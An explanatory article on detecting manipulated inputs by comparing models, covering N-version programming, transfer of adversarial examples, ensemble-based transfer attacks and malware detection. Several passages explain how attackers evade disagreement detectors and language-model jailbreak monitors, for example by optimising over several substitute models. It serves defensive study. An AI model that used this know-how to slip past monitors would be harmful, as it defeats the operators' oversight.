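# Detecting manipulated inputs by comparing models: how to choose the pair, and why ensemble diversity resists transfer attacks

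## What it means to check one model against another

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, sound recording, file or written request, into an output, such as a label, transcript or answer. An attacker can alter the input so that the model gives an output its operator does not want. Such a manipulated input often works on the targeted model but fails on others, for reasons given in the next section. Detection by model comparison relies on this difference. The operator runs two or more models on each input and raises an alarm when their outputs conflict. The system acts on the output of the primary model, while an auxiliary model receives the same input only as a check.

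The operator does not need to know in advance what an attack looks like, and can often use an off-the-shelf auxiliary model. But the method needs more computation, and it raises false alarms when either model makes an ordinary mistake. It also misses any manipulated input that produces the same wrong output from both models, because the outputs do not conflict. The method's value depends on how often this happens.

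### Classifiers and the inputs that mislead them

Many of the models are neural classifiers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. For each input, a classifier computes one raw number per possible label, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the correct label's score, which gives a loss of about 0.1 when that score is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss.

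An attacker can reverse the training calculation by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss, which produces an adversarial example. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines this, for a classifier *f* and an ordinary input *x*, as an altered input *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) while the size of the change, ‖*x′* − *x*‖, stays below a limit ε. In images, the change is often too small for a person to see. The attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one. This matters when comparing models, because two models that give different wrong labels still disagree.

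Other manipulated inputs are made without this calculation. Malware authors disguise harmful files as harmless ones, and some malware rewrites its own content each time it spreads, so two copies of one program look unrelated to anyone who compares only their content (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Diversity for Security*). A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants during training, usually by contaminating the training data. The finished model behaves normally until the pattern appears, then gives an output the attacker chose. Language models face hostile prompts, above all jailbreaks, which draw out content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve families of jailbreak, including persuasive rewordings, translation into Zulu and strings of odd characters found by automated search.

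Comparing models is unlikely to work equally well on every kind of manipulated input. A backdoor is in one model's weights, and a second model trained on clean data should not have it. A persuasive paragraph in plain English doesn't depend on any particular model's weights, so there is less reason to expect a second language model to resist it.

### The parts of the detector

The detector consists of the models, a disagreement score and a threshold. The disagreement score measures how far the models' outputs conflict on one input, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. Not every detector uses a fixed threshold. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) computed a similarity score for each of several auxiliary speech recognisers and passed the scores to a small trained classifier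 instead.

For two classifiers with confidence scores *p* and *q* over the same labels, a simple disagreement score is half the sum of the absolute differences:

*D* = ½ Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|

It is 0 when the two sets of scores are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign, both classifiers choose among three labels, and the operator has set the threshold at 0.30. The numbers below are made up.

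| Input | Primary model (stop / yield / speed limit) | Auxiliary model (stop / yield / speed limit) | Disagreement score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0.92 / 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.07 | No |
| Manipulated sign, auxiliary model unaffected | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Manipulated sign, shared wrong answer | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.82 | 0.08 | No |
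| Clean but muddy sign, auxiliary model mistaken | 0.92 / 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.57 | Yes |

On the clean sign, the absolute differences are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.02, and half their sum is 0.07. On the first manipulated sign, they are 0.66, 0.06 and 0.72, and half their sum is 0.72. The alarm shows only that the models disagree, not which one is wrong, and the operator still has to decide whether to reject the input, ask a person or fall back on a safe action.

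The input for which both models give the same wrong answer scores 0.08, almost the same as the clean sign. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also flag a large share of ordinary inputs. The muddy sign causes the opposite error, a false alarm, because the auxiliary model misclassifies it. A weak auxiliary model makes many such mistakes, so it is a poor check even if it resists every attack.

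### False alarms, detections and the AUC

The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In practice, the operator picks a tolerable false-positive rate, computes disagreement scores for a sample of ordinary inputs, and sets the threshold so that only that share of the scores falls above it.

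The threshold is then reliable only if the sample resembles the inputs the detector will see. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in the internal signals of a single language model. These detectors don't compare models, but they also raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 tidy, curated prompts, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in a collection from real users, depending on the language model.

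Researchers often report a third figure, the AUC (area under the curve), because it needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random manipulated input higher than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. Suppose every manipulated input scores higher than 95 of every 100 ordinary inputs and lower than the other 5. The AUC is 0.95. But for a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold must fall among those 5 high scores, above every manipulated input, so the detection rate is zero.

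Something close to this happens with real detectors. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues on four small chat models from 2023 and 2024, the detector with the highest AUC, 0.962 averaged over the jailbreak families, caught an average of 17.4% of the attacks at a planned false-positive rate of 1%. None of the detectors that read internal signals averaged more than 41.6% at that rate. A small shift in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. For one family of jailbreaks on one model, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A detection rate is therefore nearly uninformative without its false-positive rate, and an AUC alone is only slightly more informative.

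### What the attacker knows

These rates also depend on what the attacker knows. The simplest case to test is an attacker who knows the primary model completely, including its weights, but does not know that a detector exists. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see the primary model, so they build manipulated inputs using a substitute model that does the same job and hope the inputs also fool the primary model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both models, the disagreement score and the threshold, and uses that knowledge to design the attack.

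Papers name these attackers inconsistently, so two results reported under the same name may concern different attackers. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "zero knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector and "limited knowledge" for one who knows the type of detector but not its details. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of one network, uses "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

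A high detection rate against the unaware attacker gives no reason to expect a high rate against the informed one. The unaware attacker searches for an input that makes the primary model wrong, without regard to the auxiliary model's output, so any agreement between the two models is accidental. The informed attacker searches for inputs on which both models give the same false output. A detection rate of 99% against the unaware attacker means that shared wrong answers are rare among the inputs that attacker found. It doesn't measure how many inputs within an attacker's reach produce shared wrong answers, or how hard they are to find when an attacker searches for them.

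This has been true of detectors in general. Aldahdooh and colleagues recount an earlier study in which Carlini and a co-author broke all ten of the detectors they tested by redesigning the attack around each one. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Learning to Verify* (2026) treat the lesson as settled, and both warn that detectors which look reliable against a fixed attack can fail once the attacker also targets the detector. *Learning to Verify* also cautions that a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers may have built the attack badly or the detector may happen to block one particular method of search.

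An operator can keep the choice of auxiliary model secret, which probably slows some attackers down. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives the usual reasons for not relying on secrecy and for assuming an attacker who knows everything. Detectors' designs and code are often public, and attackers can infer or steal what is not. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, also holds that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

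It is harder to predict whether the comparison will catch an attacker who uses a substitute model, because that depends on which models the substitute resembles. If it resembles the primary model but not the auxiliary one, there is a good chance that the two models will disagree. If it resembles both, the attacker may cause them to give the same wrong answer, even without knowing that a detector exists.

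### The precedent in software: N-version programming

Engineers compared the outputs of independent programs long before anyone tried it with neural networks. Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel on every input, and the system takes the majority output. With only two versions, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement, but the disagreement still shows that something has gone wrong.

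*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives examples of systems that already had every part of the detector described above. In the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, two programs ran on different processors, and the system disconnected after a fixed delay if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. An alarm alone was useful in both systems because each had a safe state to fall back on.

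The case for the method assumed that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both fail together on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson doubted the assumption and tested it. They had nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every version. All 27 then ran on one million random inputs. Each run produced 241 results, and a version failed if any of them differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

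Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Let *pᵢ* be the failure rate of program *i*. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is *P₀* = ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), the probability that exactly one fails is *P₁* = Σ *pᵢ* ∏(1 − *pⱼ*), where the product runs over all the other programs, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. With the measured failure rates, two or more programs should fail together on 127 of a million inputs, according to the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Their test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

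Being taught at the same university does not explain the common faults, since all those Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. The faults came from the problem itself. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson mainly suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

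They were careful not to generalize too far from one application, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Their count of 1,255 also includes inputs on which the versions failed in different ways, which a comparison would catch, so it is an upper limit on the number of tests on which versions shared a wrong answer.

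Proponents of the method criticized the finding, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports milder evidence. Of the 61 distinct faults in its twenty versions, fewer than 12% showed any positive correlation, and most of the common faults were trivial ones that proper testing would have exposed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates needed for life-critical software.

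*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes and tests programs, instead of students. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry test. Those 48 produced 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the vendor or language did not remove the overlap. Among the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake.

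Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. But at the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups, because voting couldn't correct mistakes shared by two or more programs in a group.

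Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks by treating separately built speech recognisers as independently written programs. They state that independently developed programs are very unlikely to share a flaw, the assumption that Knight and Leveson had rejected. They had better support from their own field, where nobody at the time had a systematic way to make one manipulated recording work on several different recognisers.

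The software experiments also did not include an attacker. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and even across 27 programs, coincident failures occurred in only about one in 800 tests. An attacker searches for such inputs deliberately, so this rate does not apply to manipulated inputs. For those, we need to know how often the directions that mislead one network also mislead another.

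## Why an attack on one model often fails on another

An attacker usually misleads a neural network by moving the input along the gradient of the network's loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Two networks that do the same job can have very different gradients at the same input, so a change that sharply raises one network's loss may hardly affect the other's.

### Two linear models

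Let F and G be two classifiers that each compute a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. The weights are fixed, so each model's gradient is the same at every input. Suppose both gradients have length 1, and each model changes its answer once the input has moved 0.5 along that model's own gradient. A push in another direction moves the score less, by the length of the push times the cosine of the angle between the push and the gradient.

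An attacker who knows only F pushes the input 0.6 along F's gradient, slightly more than is needed to change F's answer. This also moves the input along G's gradient, by 0.6 times the gradient similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At a similarity of 0.9, the input moves 0.54 along G's gradient, which is enough to change G's answer, so the attack transfers. At 0.3, it moves 0.18, and G's answer stays correct.

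An attacker who knows both models can do better by pushing the input in the direction halfway between their gradients than by following either gradient. That direction has a cosine of √((1 + *c*)/2) with each gradient, where *c* is the gradient similarity, and a push of 0.5 divided by that cosine fools both models.

| Gradient similarity | Effect on G of a 0.6 push along F's gradient | Push along F's gradient needed to fool both | Smallest push that fools both |
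|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0 | No push is enough | 0.71 |

When the similarity between the two models' gradients drops from 0.9 to 0.3, an attacker who follows F's gradient needs a perturbation three times as large to fool both models. An attacker who knows both models needs one only 21% larger. Even if the gradients are orthogonal, that attacker needs a perturbation only 41% larger to fool both models than to fool one.

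The push needed to fool every model grows slowly as models are added. If *N* models have orthogonal gradients, the smallest push that fools them all is 0.5√*N*, so the operator must run four models to double it and nine to triple it. If every pair of gradients instead has a similarity of *c*, the smallest push is 0.5√(*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)), which never exceeds 0.5/√*c* however many models the operator runs. At a similarity of 0.3, that limit is 0.91.

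Diversity therefore stops transfer far better than it stops an attacker who knows every model.

### Bounds on transferability

Real networks are not linear, and their gradients change from one input to the next. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved limits on transferability that allow for this. The limits use the following quantities:

- *x* is an ordinary input with correct label *y*. *L*(*x*, *y*) is F's loss and *M*(*x*, *y*) is G's. Each model outputs the label with the lowest loss.
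- The attack adds a change δ of length at most ε and aims for a false label *t*. It succeeds on F with probability at least 1 − α.
- η(F) and η(G) are the shares of ordinary inputs that the models get wrong. ξ(F) and ξ(G) are their average losses on ordinary inputs.
- *S*ₘᵢₙ and *S*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest gradient similarity between the two models over all inputs and labels.
- β measures smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its gradients at two inputs never differ by more than β times the distance between the inputs. A linear loss has β = 0, and a larger β means a rougher model.
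- *B* is an upper limit on the length of both models' gradients.
- *T* is the probability that both models are right on *x* and both output *t* on the altered input.

The lower bound is

*T* ≥ (1 − α) − (η(F) + η(G)) − [ε(1 + α) + *c*(F)(1 − α)] / (*c*(G) + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (*c*(G) + ε)] × √(2 − 2*S*ₘᵢₙ)

with

*c*(F) = max over *x* of [min over *k* of *L*(*x* + δ, *k*) − *L*(*x*, *t*) + βε²/2] / ‖∇*L*(*x*, *t*)‖

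*c*(G) = min over *x* of [min over *k* of *M*(*x* + δ, *k*) − *M*(*x*, *t*) − βε²/2] / ‖∇*M*(*x*, *t*)‖

Here *k* runs over all labels. Both numbers are normally negative. The absolute value of each is roughly the distance an input must move along the gradient before the model outputs *t*. F's number is for its easiest input, and G's is for its hardest.

The proof starts with an attack that makes F output *t*. To succeed, δ must move the input far enough down F's gradient for that label, within a curvature error of βε²/2. Two unit vectors with cosine *S* are √(2 − 2*S*) apart, so the distance δ moves along G's gradient differs from the distance it moves along F's by at most ε√(2 − 2*S*ₘᵢₙ). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, turns this into a probability that G also outputs *t*. The proof then subtracts the inputs that either model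 already gets wrong.

The upper bound is

*T* ≤ (ξ(F) + ξ(G)) / (*ℓ*ₘᵢₙ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*ₘₐₓ)/2)) − βε²)

where *ℓ*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest loss that either model gives the false label *t* on any ordinary input. It holds only if the denominator is positive.

The attack succeeds on both models only if the correct label's loss overtakes the false label's loss on each. But the angle between δ and at least one of the two models' gradients is at least half the angle between the gradients. On that model, δ has at most √((1 + *S*ₘₐₓ)/2) of the effect of a push of the same size straight along the gradient. The attack can then succeed only if that model's loss on the ordinary input was already high, and Markov's inequality limits how many such inputs there are. The 1 inside the bracket accounts for the false label's loss also falling.

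Yang and colleagues also give bounds of nearly the same form for attacks that accept any wrong label. Both bounds rise with gradient similarity.

The lower bound shows the direction in which similarity and smoothness affect transfer, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks transfer. Yang and colleagues summarize it as *C* − *k*√(1 − *S*), with *C* and *k* positive. However, even if the gradients match perfectly and neither model errs on ordinary inputs, the bound exceeds zero only if *c*(G) is greater than *c*(F), which means G must be easier to fool at its hardest input than F is at its easiest. That condition fails even when G is an exact copy of F, in which case every successful attack transfers.

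To illustrate the upper bound, suppose both average losses are 0.1, *ℓ*ₘᵢₙ = 3 (neither model ever gives the false label a score above about 5% on an ordinary input), *B* = 2, ε = 0.5 and β = 1. At most 27% of attacks can then fool both models if their gradients are perfectly aligned, and at most 19% if the gradients are orthogonal. The difference is small because the proof covers every change of length ε or less, including one computed on both models together. The same factor, √((1 + *S*ₘₐₓ)/2), determined how large a change the informed attacker needed in the linear example. An attack computed on F alone will usually transfer much less often than the bound allows.

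### Why low gradient similarity is not enough

If β rises from 1 to 4 in the same example, the limit for orthogonal gradients rises from 19% to 68%. At a similarity of 0.3, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

A gradient describes the loss only near one input. If a model's gradient has length 1 and β is 4, a push of 0.5 can change the gradient by as much as 2, which is enough to reverse it. Two such models can have orthogonal gradients at the original photograph and parallel ones a short distance away, where the attack ends up. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two jagged decision boundaries, the surfaces on which a model's answer changes. The boundaries can cross at right angles almost everywhere and still run arbitrarily close together, so nearly any push that crosses one also crosses the other.

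Measuring gradient similarity on a sample of ordinary inputs can make a pair of models look safer than it is. The bound depends on the highest similarity anywhere an attack can reach, and the average over ordinary inputs can be far lower. Training can also reduce the measured similarity without removing the weakness. In tests on small photographs by Yang and colleagues, a group of networks trained for low similarity alone got 0% right under a strong repeated attack, while a group also trained for smoothness got 50.5% right.

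### Why attacks transfer at all

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so if the gradients of two networks were unrelated, attacks would almost never transfer. Attacks often do transfer, and researchers have proposed several explanations. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) includes the explanations that different models learn similar knowledge and that the regions of inputs that mislead them overlap. These are compatible, since models that learn similar things should also fail in similar regions.

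Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many of the changes that fool one network also fool another in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. For each image, they built a set of mutually orthogonal changes that all pointed partly along the gradient. If every change has a cosine of at least *a* with the gradient, the set can hold at most 1/*a*² changes, or 25 for a cosine of 0.2. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 such changes per image that fooled a simple network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the changes fooled the simple network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%.

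The overlap was smaller for two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. About 15 orthogonal changes fooled the attacked network, but only about 2 of them also fooled the other. Random mixtures still fooled the other network 63% of the time. Misleading inputs thus form broad regions, and even a modest overlap gives an attacker many inputs that fool both networks.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together. For one pair of networks, an attack had to move an input an average distance of 1.64 to cross the attacked network's boundary, and the other network's boundary was 0.32 away from that point. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, increased this gap to 0.63. The attacks moved inputs a distance of 5, so they went past both boundaries.

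Overshooting helps explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. In the linear example at a similarity of 0.9, a push of 0.5 moves G by only 0.45 and fails, but a push of 0.6 succeeds. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the attacked model. These hardly transferred, even to a copy of the same network saved at epoch 80 of its 100 training epochs. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported that the attack most likely to fool its own model might be the least likely to transfer. A high success rate on the primary model therefore doesn't indicate whether the attack will also fool the auxiliary model.

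*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the closeness of these boundaries, and so the transfer of attacks, to the data. Images contain faint patterns that help predict the labels of new images but that a small change can erase or reverse. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data tend to learn the same brittle patterns, so an attack that manipulates those patterns works on all the classifiers that learned them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training different architectures on a set in which only the brittle patterns helped to predict the labels. Architectures that learned more from this set were more open to attacks computed on the classifier used to build it, as expected if they share more of its brittle patterns.

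Some attacks don't need a model. Tramèr and colleagues took images of the digits 3 and 7 and shifted each one towards the average of the other class, leaving the digits easy for people to read. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The convolutional network lost much less accuracy than the others, but an operator can't count on a different architecture to stop an attack that follows the structure of the task.

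Attacks don't always transfer, however. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on the same images of 3s and 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then marked each image by giving two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The linear model could not use the mark, because neither pixel alone distinguishes a 3 from a 7, but the quadratic model could multiply the two values and learned to rely on the product. Each model was still easy to fool, but with a different change, and neither change transferred. As in the linear example, learning different patterns blocks transfer completely, but an attacker who knows both models only has to combine the two small changes to fool both.

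Real data rarely separates so neatly, but training networks differently may have a similar effect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, reports that brittle patterns useful to networks with one learning objective are of little use to networks with another. For instance, attacks computed on a classifier trained with labels transferred poorly to networks trained by contrasting images with one another. If this holds generally, changing an auxiliary model's learning objective may make it more useful than changing only its architecture.

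An attacker can also choose a substitute model whose attacks are likely to transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that ordinary image networks share few features with one another, but that a network trained to withstand very small attacks shares features with every ordinary network tested. Attacks computed on this slightly robust network transferred better, even when they aimed for a specific false label and the target was a transformer, which has a very different architecture. Two ordinary networks that look diverse when compared with each other may therefore share a weakness that attacks computed on a third network can exploit.

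Demontis and colleagues (2019) explained transfer in terms of gradient alignment and model complexity. Alignment is the cosine between the two models' input gradients, as in the linear example. Complexity matters because a very flexible substitute has an irregular loss surface, and an attack computed on it tends to exploit irregularities that the other model lacks.

Gradient alignment can't fully explain transfer, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 306 ordered pairs of 18 image classifiers and found that attacks computed on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but not the other way round. Attacks computed on VGG networks transferred best overall. Before relying on a pair, an operator should test transfer in both directions and from other models an attacker might use.

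### Attacks computed on several models

An attacker who can't see either of the operator's models can still compute one attack on several substitutes, hoping to find a weakness that all such models share. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) set aside each of five image classifiers in turn and computed attacks on the other four. When any wrong label counted as success, the attacks transferred almost perfectly to the one set aside.

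A theory of why this works came later. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the unknown target as a random draw from a large population of possible models. Let *R*(*z*) be the average loss that an altered input *z* causes across that population, and let *z*\* be the input within the attacker's reach that causes the highest average. The transferability error is *R*(*z*\*) − *R*(*z*), so an error of zero means that the attacker has found the most transferable input available. If *f* is a model's numerical output, *f̄* its average over the population and the loss is (*f* − *y*)², then

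transferability error = *R*(*z*\*) − (*f̄* − *y*)² − Var(*f*)

This is the textbook split of average squared error into squared bias and variance. Yao and colleagues call the squared bias "vulnerability" and the variance "diversity". They conclude that an attacker should choose substitutes that are both strong and diverse, but acknowledge that these aims conflict.

A small example shows the conflict, with 1 as the correct answer and −1 as the wrong one. If half the models are fooled, the average output is 0, so vulnerability is 1, diversity is 1 and the average loss is 2. If every model is fooled, vulnerability is 4, diversity is 0 and the average loss is 4. The attacker gains more when all the models are wrong than when they disagree. Because the equation is an identity, it doesn't prove that more diverse substitutes produce better attacks. That claim rests more on experiments, including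 those that Yao and colleagues ran with 54 models. Comparing models would expose many attacks when half the models are fooled, but none when all of them are.

Yao and colleagues also show that the error is at most twice the largest gap between the average loss on the attacker's substitutes and the average over the population. Part of their limit on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of substitutes *N* grows, and it is smaller for simpler models. They advise attackers to use more substitutes, to make them more diverse, and to simplify them if they overfit. (Their summary of earlier work states that lower gradient similarity improves transfer, which is the reverse of what Yang and colleagues proved.)

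A diverse ensemble helps an operator because its models fail differently, but it also helps an attacker avoid relying on the peculiarities of any single substitute model. The theory assumes that the target comes from the same population as the substitutes. A popular public model fits this assumption well, but an auxiliary model with unusual training data or an unusual learning objective fits it less well.

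Other work studies the shape of the loss surface. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links transfer to how flat the loss is around the altered input and how close that input lies to a local optimum of each substitute. Flatness matters because a slightly different model then has a similar loss at the same point. An attack built on these properties worked against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, whose internals were hidden from the researchers. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that concludes flatness alone doesn't determine transfer.

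### Resistance and detection

So far, transfer has mostly meant that the second model also gives a wrong answer, not necessarily the same one. That definition suits resistance, which requires the second model to answer correctly. Detection only requires the two models to disagree, so it still works if both are wrong but give different labels.

The bounds for an attack aimed at a specific label therefore apply directly to detection, because *T* counts only the inputs on which both models output that label. The bounds for an attack aimed at any wrong label apply to resistance. They also limit how often both models give the same wrong answer, but only loosely, because they include cases in which the models give different wrong answers.

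Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often two models disagree on altered inputs. Suppose each model errs on at most a share *r* of ordinary inputs, and the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between ordinary and altered inputs. The models then disagree on at most a share 2*r* + ρ of the altered inputs. With *r* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, comparing labels could detect at most 7% of them.

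This result still leaves plenty of room for detection. If the alteration doesn't change what the input really shows, the same reasoning implies that a model is wrong on at most *r* + ρ of the altered inputs. An attack that fools F 90% of the time must then have a ρ of at least 0.89, which raises the limit on disagreement to at least 91%. Successful attacks of this kind are statistically unusual even when they look normal to a person.

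To measure how often the second model is wrong in the same way, Waseda and colleagues counted the outcomes separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used one network, ResNet-18, to compute attacks on 5,000 photographs, each aimed at a random false label, and tested whether the attacks also fooled another network, VGG-16. They then repeated the test with attacks computed on ResNet-18 and a third network, DenseNet-121, together.

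| Outcome | Attack computed on ResNet-18 | Attack computed on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 fooled | 4,586 | 3,012 |
| VGG-16 still right | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| VGG-16 wrong, with a different label | 250 | 216 |
| VGG-16 wrong, with the same label | 426 | 842 |
| Resistance: share on which VGG-16 stayed right | 85.3% | 64.9% |
| Detection: share on which the labels differed | 90.7% | 72.0% |

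The percentages in the last two rows are shares of the attacks that fooled ResNet-18. Detection exceeded resistance by only five to seven percentage points because VGG-16, when fooled, usually gave the same wrong label. Adding DenseNet-121 made the attack less reliable against ResNet-18 but nearly doubled the number of shared wrong answers. An attacker trying to evade the detector would accept that trade-off. The figures don't include a false-positive rate because Waseda and colleagues studied transfer on images that the models classified correctly before the attack.

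The pattern held across the main experiments on three image collections. Most fooled models gave the same wrong answer, and the share of models fooled rose and fell with the share giving that answer, with a correlation above 0.99. Both shares were higher for networks of the same family. Larger changes to the image produced more shared wrong answers, while the share of different wrong answers stayed level or grew.

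Even very similar models sometimes gave different wrong answers. Under one attack, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same data in a different order, did so in around 20% of cases. Waseda and colleagues explain this by extending the account of brittle patterns. An altered image can contain both faint dog patterns and faint frog patterns, which the networks weight differently.

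To test whether an altered image can contain useful patterns for two different false labels, Waseda and colleagues altered training images so that one network classified them under one false label and a second network under another. They then trained new networks on these images, using one set of false labels or the other, and tested them on ordinary photographs. In most cases the new networks did far better than chance, with accuracies of 51.3% and 71.0% in two of the CIFAR-10 runs, so the images must have contained useful patterns for both labels. One run reached only 10.2%, no better than guessing among ten classes, although they count it as support.

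In the same experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of both networks chose a different false label for each. On CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another collection of photographs, more than 90% of the altered images made each network output the label chosen for it. Such an attacker could presumably also make both networks output the same false label.

The gap between resistance and detection also depends on how many outputs are possible. Speech recognisers produce whole sentences, so two fooled recognisers can differ in far more ways than two fooled image classifiers with ten labels. But having many labels doesn't guarantee a large gap. Waseda and colleagues tested classifiers that distinguish 100 types of aircraft. Random errors would coincide about 1% of the time, but attacks that accepted any wrong label often produced the same one in both models. With only two labels, such as harmful and harmless,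 the gap disappears because a fooled auxiliary model always makes the same mistake as the primary model. Comparing them then detects the attack only when the auxiliary model is right.

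## Malware detection: split votes as a sign of evasion

Malware detectors choose between only two labels, malicious and benign, so comparing them can reveal evasion only if some of them still give the right label. In *When a Tree Falls* (2016), Smutz and Stavrou tested how often this happens in PDFrate, a public detector of malicious PDF documents. PDFrate is a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote. The study is an early example of comparing models to detect evasion, and Smutz and Stavrou measured the method on both real traffic and attacks that other researchers had designed.

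### From votes to a verdict

A decision tree classifies a document as malicious or benign by testing its features one after another. PDFrate uses 202 features of a document's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects and the position of the end-of-file marker. A program called the feature extractor computes them once, and every tree works from the same list.

Smutz and Stavrou (2015) report in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* that PDFrate has 1,000 trees. Each tree trains on a random part of the training data. For each question in a tree, the training procedure tries 42 randomly chosen features and keeps the one that best separates the two classes. The trees therefore learn different ways to separate the same two classes.

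Let *v* be the share of trees that vote "malicious". An ordinary forest calls a document malicious when *v* is above 0.5. Smutz and Stavrou also computed the agreement among the trees:

*A* = 2|*v* − 0.5|

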